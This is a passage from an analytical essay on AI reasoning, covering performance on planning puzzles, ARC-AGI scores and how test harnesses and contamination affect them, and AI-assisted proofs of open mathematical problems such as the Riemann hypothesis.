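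*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the same approach fails on Checkers Jumping. With the strategy in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but at a few positions they were wrong more than half the time, and voting can't correct a mistake that the majority makes. GPT-5.2 with voting never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers a side but solved it 96% of the time with 16. The 16-checker puzzle takes more moves, so length can't explain the failure at 15. The hard positions also differed between models, so they don't seem to be inherently hard.

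Pushkin and Abbé overcame most of them by having the model write out the next eight moves instead of one when votes disagreed, which could reveal that a move led nowhere. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers a side and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. It ran at a low reasoning setting throughout, so these figures probably understate what it can do.

### General procedures and shortcuts

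Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, have found both general procedures and shortcuts behind such answers. The mechanism that Goodfire traced in Llama 3.1 8B handles months, weekdays and ordinary sums in the same way, so it is more than a list of stored answers. The one-column carrying rule in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, however, is a shortcut.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 is harder to classify. It combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so a good enough estimate and the last digit determine the answer. The method is sound for sums of this size.

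Estimating the size of an answer and working out its last digit isn't enough for long multiplication. The product 347 × 286 is 99,242. Someone who knows only that the answer is between 99,000 and 100,000 and ends in 2 still has a hundred candidates, because the hundreds and tens digits could be anything. Dziri and colleagues found that models often got the outer digits of a product right when the whole answer was wrong, as one would expect if they relied on this kind of shortcut. Such shortcuts would explain how a model can be excellent at small sums and poor at three-digit products.

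All this concerns a single forward pass in fairly small models. A model solving the Tower of Hanoi runs thousands of passes, and part of the procedure is in the text it has already written. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on Blocksworld and found that it often put all the blocks on the table, then built the goal from the bottom up. This uses more moves than necessary, but it is a general procedure because it works for any number of blocks. A model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation. But the plans here were valid, and it is hard to see how a model could produce long valid plans for new problems without something like this method.

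GPT-5.2's errors in Checkers Jumping were concentrated at a few positions, and other models' errors at different ones. If GPT-5.2 simply applied the strategy in its prompt, its errors would be spread fairly evenly over the moves. The concentration suggests that it sometimes responds to how a position looks instead of following the strategy. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low throughout, so the same model can apparently follow one strategy consistently and another only at some positions.

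### Which failures outlasted better models

The failure on plain Blocksworld has disappeared, at least at the puzzle sizes where it first became well known, and Gemini 3.1 Pro now does nearly as well when the puzzle's words are disguised. Both weaknesses had looked like evidence that language models only retrieve plans they have seen. Training on reasoning seems to have removed most of the problem without a new kind of network.

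Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly on problems about planetary rovers, solving only 16 of 45, while the best conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Models can now solve many standard problems, so *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines how close their Blocksworld plans come to the shortest ones. Finding the shortest plan is hard for any system because the work can grow very rapidly with the number of blocks.

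Some researchers still see no sign of real planning. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, found that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule with their first action. On average, only 3.55 actions per plan could be carried out, though the best plans had 9.47. They infer that the models don't track how the situation changes. But these figures are averages over many models, so they don't establish that the best ones fail this way.

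The most persistent failure is that models working without tools lose accuracy over long sequences of steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and argues that their accuracy still collapses once a solution needs more steps than they can track. Yiu's tests on tracking permutations suggest the same. But the length at which models fail varies by task. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, more than the 1,023 moves needed for the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. The elevator problem is more forgiving because passengers can travel in almost any order, but each step still had to be legal.

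Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to a model's own earlier mistakes, which make further ones more likely. That can't explain the first mistake in a solution, which is enough to fail the Tower of Hanoi. The rest of the decline seems to come from difficulty finding the current position in a long text. Fresh starts, voting and looking a few moves ahead have each helped models get further without changing the network. Long unaided execution is therefore a persistent weakness, but the evidence so far suggests that the limit is probably not fixed.

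## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

A model may still recognise a famous puzzle from its rules after the parts are renamed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did with Blocksworld. So a test of general reasoning needs tasks that the training data can't contain. François Chollet began building such tests in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has released two harder successors.

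### How contamination raises scores

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. Many tests end up on the web, often with their answers, and developers collect training text there. A contaminated score reflects both memory and ability, and outsiders can rarely separate the two because leading developers don't publish their training data.

One way to estimate how much memory contributes to a score is to rebuild the test from new material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that the model's score fell to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Security researchers often publish detailed explanations of old vulnerabilities, so Astra may have memorized how to exploit some of them. But the new version may also be harder, in which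 case memory explains only part of the drop.

### Three generations of tasks

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one public task, the inputs show green lines on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that yellow fills the areas the lines completely enclose. Most people see this rule within seconds.

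Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant the test to resist memorisation. People made the tasks by hand, each with its own rule, so remembering one helps little with the next. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting. Official scores come from private tasks. The foundation uses one private set for models that run on their developers' servers and guards another more closely for competitions.

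ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. In one public task, a key shows small coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver must give each grey shape elsewhere in the grid the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first test and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

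ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. The games avoid numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

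The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

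### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The first competition on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, while GPT-3 solved none. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that language models took four years to get from 0% to 5%. Then o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

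The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took that score as conclusive evidence that o3 wasn't AGI. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 then went from almost completely unsolved to nearly solved in a little over five months.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
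| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computation |
| 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% |
| March 2026 | Four leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
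| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% in the standard harness, 99.9% in OpenAI's |

In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a very large gain for one model generation. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, came from a different harness.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 score measures

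ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently a model completes levels compared with humans, not the percentage of games it solves. For each level, the foundation awards (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is a human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that needs 40 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 4%. A model that needs more than five times the baseline gets nothing, because the official run stops there.

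Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that completes all but the last level can therefore get at most 67%.

Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries mostly tried out moves until a combination won. A player who forms a correct idea of the game early needs far fewer moves. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. The score measures how much experience a model needs with a new game, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but it doesn't account for how much computation the model uses or what it learned beforehand.

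At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player on each level, counting only people who finished it. The foundation had found that on at least one level, a lucky early choice could produce a move count nobody else could match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good play on some levels could make up for a poor result on another. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they don't explain the later gains.

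ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that humans score 100%, but this means only that at least two people finished every game. The foundation's records for the 25 public games list 342 attempts, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same kind of records that the average tester scored 48%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the human score above 90%, which seems much too high for a typical person.

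ARC Prize reports that, with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median leaves out people who gave up or got stuck, so Astra was being compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

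The Astra run behind the 96% figure cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, whereas the human participants cost about $13 for each game they attempted. The higher cost doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, but it does mean that the model and the people were efficient in different ways.

### How much the harness contributes

In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a full-length Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% on simple puzzles. They found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

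OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. Any customer who builds software on OpenAI's models can use both settings.

The foundation later ran Astra both ways, at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
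|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning-effort setting. In the standard harness, more effort usually helped a lot, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct its understanding on every turn. But it did better there with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

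Memory therefore accounts for much of the performance, but it only preserves what the model has already figured out. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two settings, even though its games were easier. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models themselves.

The standard harness also does not seem to be the fairer comparison with people. It deletes a model's reasoning after each move, whereas the human participants could remember at move 50 what they were thinking at move 49. The foundation uses this harness to treat all developers' models alike, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with these conditions.

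A harness can also contain knowledge of the test, which is a more serious problem. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that settings are fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test. He also rules out harnesses that contain information about the benchmark's format. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, apparently on the public games. A perfect score on those games means little by itself, because anyone can study them in advance. The foundation has published software that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

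Researchers built a specialised harness around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and it evidently transferred to one new game but not to another. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. For a while, the foundation took this as direct evidence that specialised harnesses don't transfer to new games, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The difficulty of the games explains the two results just as easily, since people also found bp35 much harder, with two of 14 finishing it compared with six of 12 for tr87.

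### Whether the laboratories trained for the test

Keeping test tasks private stops a developer from training on the exact questions, but not from training on thousands of similar ones. The developer can have a model invent and solve new tasks in the style of the public ones, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private tasks will closely resemble something the model has practised.

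The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. The foundation gives models the grids as digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor which colour each digit stands for, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think later called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which is correct. Gemini's training data must have included plenty of ARC material. This shows that Gemini was familiar with the format, but not that it had memorised any answers.

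Chollet expected the same pressure on ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, before the launch, he wrote that leading models did very poorly but that scores would "go up fast" if big laboratories targeted the test. He expected scores to come close to the maximum in about a year. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which gives specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much the company trained Astra on similar games.

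If Astra's gain came mainly from narrow practice, its other scores should have improved much less. The evidence is mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 tests into one index, ranked Astra clearly first among 268 models. On the index from Artificial Analysis, Astra only tied with Sol, and TNW reports that it did worse than Sol on scientific programming and on reasoning about long texts. Narrow practice would produce a very large gain on one test and small losses on others, but so could a real improvement in exploring and planning, which those other tests hardly use.

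Direct leakage is another possibility. When the foundation tests a model like Astra, it sends the semi-private games to the developer's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games could end up in the training data. A high score on the 55 fully private games would remove this doubt.

The result would still have some value if the model had practised on invented games. Someone who has played hundreds of video games learns a new one faster than someone who has played none, and we don't say she has memorised it. If the private games were new to the model, the result would still count as general reasoning in eggsyntax's sense, though a system that had practised on a million similar games would get less credit under Chollet's definition.

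### How Astra plays an unfamiliar game

The recordings of play are more informative than the scores. In the spring, ARC Prize read 160 of them from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models identified what individual keys did but couldn't combine the observations. In the game cd82, Opus identified the key that rotated the container by the fourth step and the key that dipped it in paint by the sixth, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about sand. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

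Winning a level didn't necessarily help a model with the next one. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no harm there, but the second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines. Opus kept this belief and never recovered.

By June there was some progress. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 playing ar25, a game about reflections. By the fifth frame, the model had identified that a blue piece and an orange piece moved as mirror images, and had located the mirror line between them. It still pursued the wrong intermediate goals on later levels.

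Astra kept much more precise notes. In one game with parts that extend and retract, it made up a shorthand for the position and its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, the kind of check Opus 4.7 had needed in ka59. The human players had no such tools, so this test gives little evidence of how Astra compares with people.

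Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. But Astra produced these symbols itself, so they raise the same difficulty for his view as the programs Frieder's agents wrote.

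Astra must have adapted to some extent while playing these games. Practice may have taught it how to explore, and the harness let it keep what it had found, but unless the private games had leaked, it had to learn how each one worked by playing it. For games of this size, that refutes the claim that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar situation while their weights stay fixed. Astra may not be quite a standard transformer, since the press reported that OpenAI gave it "recurrent depth", but Opus 5 had already made substantial progress on the same games.

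### Why the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra matches human efficiency on these games, but the definition covers far more than games. ARC Prize points out that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format, that the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and that every game has a definite goal. Real work is often unpredictable, and deciding what the goal should be can be a large part of it. TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

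The foundation had said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the fact. Chollet argued in March that any true AGI would eventually solve the games, since ordinary people can. It doesn't follow that any system that solves them is an AGI. The foundation also describes the gap it measures as a moving target and designs each new test around things that current systems do badly, so low scores are almost guaranteed at first. A low score identifies a weakness in that year's models, and on all three tests so far the weakness has proved temporary.

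Even so, the speed surprised Chollet. In a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex, he recalled his forecast of about a year and wrote that "the progress that Astra represents happened about 2x faster than I anticipated". Pixel Magazine reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI. When he made the one-year forecast, he had said the time would depend on how much laboratories targeted the test. Without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra, it is impossible to say how much of the half-year difference reflects faster progress in general ability and how much reflects practice.

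## What the solution of open mathematical problems shows

Practice on similar games may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. This doubt applies less to open problems in mathematics, because even a model trained on every solved problem in the literature cannot recall a solution that nobody has found. It could still recall most of the ideas that the solution needs, since the literature may already contain them.

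### The results of autumn 2026

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, traces these results back to May, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The table lists the main results since September.

| Date | Result | Who | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | OpenAI | Lean |
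| 6 October | Hundreds of open problems in many fields | OpenAI | Lean, where OpenAI supplied a formal proof |
| 20 November | Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 23 November | VP and VNP differ | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Lean |
| 23 November | Faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees | Three computer scientists with GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors |
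| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming; polynomial Hirsch conjecture false | OpenAI | Lean, for the Hirsch result |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's model proved that a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity in finite time, at least if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the 166-page solution cost at least about $15 million in computation and built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered.

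Counts of the October release vary. Williams gives 706 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

The proofs about VP and VNP concern circuits that add and multiply numbers. Such circuits can compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* table in polynomial size. The permanent differs from the determinant only in some plus and minus signs, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that it has no polynomial-size circuits. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the two companies' lower bounds on the size of circuits for the permanent. Leaving out constants, Anthropic's is roughly *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), and OpenAI's is *n* raised to the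 power (log *n*)^(1/4). Both eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, as Valiant conjectured.

The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the last two problems in the table the big open ones in optimisation. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, for example, finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. OpenAI's algorithm solves these problems efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The Hirsch conjecture held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

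### What Lean checks

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the exact definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B in the list is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Anyone can check such a list without understanding it, and so can a computer.

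Lean is a programming language for writing proofs this precisely. Its logic is richer than Hilbert's, but a fairly short program called the kernel still checks every step. If one step in 17 million lines doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

People still have to check a few things when a kernel verifies a proof. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before the Riemann proof appeared: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The first question was easier than usual to answer here because the target was the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, rather than one Alpöge and Claude had written for the occasion.

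Bugs in proof checkers' kernels have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, so independent mathematicians ran Alpöge's code through several different checkers, and all of them accepted it. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, though several without one had.

If Lean has checked a proof, the theorem is true, but the check doesn't show how a person or an AI system found the proof. The case for general reasoning therefore has to come from other evidence.

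### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. If each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million. The generalised version makes a similar claim about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

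Before November, the best result of this kind came from OpenAI's October release. The Riemann hypothesis, in its usual form, is that certain zeros of the zeta function lie exactly on one line. OpenAI's proof shows that they lie within 3/8 of that line.

Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, published his Lean code with a four-page note. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Its timeline runs from another OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a simpler proof of a similar theorem about curves. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number.

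Alpöge writes that a simplified version of the problem gave him the plan of combining two quite different ideas, and that he guided the work to the corresponding setting in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example concerns theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A chain of them can imitate Stepanov's repeated vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts.

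Every lift brings the same gain, but the loss from controlling the chain grows with the square of its length. The best balance between the two comes at about √X, which produces the square-root error that the hypothesis predicts. Alpöge says that tens of such moments occurred.

This is an Anthropic employee's account of an Anthropic product, and not all of it is literal. The note says a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and the real one is about 60,000. Other people can confirm from the code that the proof uses long chains of theta lifts, but they have to rely on his account of who came up with which ideas.

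### Search with an automatic checker

A sceptic can accept every theorem and still deny that the systems reasoned, because they may have produced enormous numbers of attempts and kept whatever passed the checker. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) compares the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calls Deep Blue an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. Using a related image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge found a book containing a proof in the Library of Babel, which holds every possible book, and took it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

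Blind search can't explain how these systems solve open problems, because there are far too many possible proofs. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices with ten sensible options each, and only one of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences works. If a checker could identify the right option after every choice, 10,000 tries would be enough. But the proof checker Lean can confirm only that an intermediate result is true, not that it helps prove the theorem, and most true statements about prime numbers, for example, don't help prove a given theorem about them. The system needs good judgement about which results to pursue, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

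The comparison with Deep Blue fits the amount of computation better than the method. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue only to play chess, whereas Claude is a language model that people also use for writing and software. The comparison also fits the spanning-tree result poorly. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the problem of finding one in strictly linear time without randomness had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song write that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument themselves before simplifying it, so its acceptance didn't depend on a formal checker, though checkers may have played a role in Astra's training.

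Part of the objection still holds. A $15 million computation may include a very large number of failed attempts, so the final proofs are weak evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds. Marcus's older argument was about that kind of reliability.

### Recombination of known ideas

Marcus also wrote two days after the announcement that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. Much of what people have since found in it is familiar. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The two proofs about VP and VNP look similar to Aaronson, who describes them as a highly nontrivial kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. (Diagonalisation means constructing an object that differs from every item on a list.)

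Human mathematicians also work mostly with ideas they learned from others. In March, before any of this, Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would seem to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The proof seems to meet at least the second condition. Alpöge also describes one of the two ideas he started from as "new and shocking", though in the passages Mowshowitz quotes he doesn't say whether it came from him, Claude or somebody else.

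The objection also conflicts with Chollet's original expectation that a model that only blends stored patterns would fail on unfamiliar problems. If blending known ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a system limited to blending can solve a problem that no one had solved in 167 years. It might then be accurate to say that the system only blends patterns, but that would no longer be a reason to expect it to fail.

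Häggström considers it mostly wishful thinking to reply that the problem must have been easier than people thought. The reply is true in a trivial sense, since the solution surprised nearly everyone. Days before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. But the only evidence that the problem was easy is that a machine helped to solve it, and by that reasoning no machine could ever solve a hard problem.

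### Human choice and direction

Marcus's most specific objection is that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone, and that an AGI wouldn't have needed a guide. Alpöge's note supports the factual part of this objection, since Alpöge came up with the plan and chose the setting.

Models produced other results with much less guidance. By Quanta's count, most of the October results each came from a single prompt. In August, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to resolve it but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that the model offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. The paper lists Claude as its author and attributes the argument and its verification to the model, while crediting Sumner with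 posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

Comparing August, when Claude failed, with November doesn't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the model, the available computation and the published mathematics had all changed by then, and OpenAI's October results had given him a starting point. Persiflage doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in directing AI and how much from access to better models, but suspects some of both. An informative experiment would run the same model with each of several mathematicians and with no mathematician, on equal computing budgets.

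People also chose all the problems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that they always should, because a machine can't decide what matters to us. His argument is about who should set the aims of mathematics and has little bearing on whether the systems reason. A doctoral student still reasons when her supervisor picks the problem. The selection of problems does matter for measuring performance, because a list of several hundred solved problems gives no success rate unless we also know how many the model tried.

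### Proofs that nobody yet understands

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that reading the proof's 17 million lines would take more than 13 years of full working days. She also quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who had said a year earlier that he would not count an enormous Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight.

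That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but as an objection to machine reasoning, it confuses whether people understand the proof with whether the system that found it was reasoning. Human proofs can also be too much for any one person to understand. A commenter on Persiflage's post gave the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accept even though nobody understands the full proof.

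A proof that people can read isn't necessarily right either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

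The unreadability may also be temporary. Alpöge wrote that he expected someone to simplify the proof massively. Within five days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000 (McBurnett puts one of the shorter versions at about 300,000). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published a 265-page explanation that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote at his direction. The company Axiom extended the method to further cases within ten days, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

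These are better evidence of reasoning than the original code, because shortening or explaining an argument usually requires some understanding of which parts are essential. However, Tao calls AI's record on mathematical exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

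### Success in a single field

Marcus argues that Alpöge and Claude relied on resources that other fields lack. At least hundreds of people spent years building Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics and is presumably of little use in biology, business or robotics. Williams also raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

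Aaronson is impatient with such objections. In September he complained about people who say they will reconsider once AI does something dramatic, then discount it when it happens. His complaint is fair against anyone who had named a Millennium Prize problem as the test, but it only partly applies to Marcus. According to Häggström, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. But that same year Marcus also predicted that methods with automatic verification would help mathematics more than other fields, which is roughly what has happened.

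Mathematics, unlike chess, involves many different tasks. The autumn's results concern fluids, prime numbers, circuits, networks and polyhedra, and few human mathematicians could contribute to all of these. But the problems all have exact statements and an agreed standard of success. Even the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the Riemann proof as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, expected the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be tested in this way. Proofs can't show how well the systems do without such a test.

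### Which built-in limits the results refute

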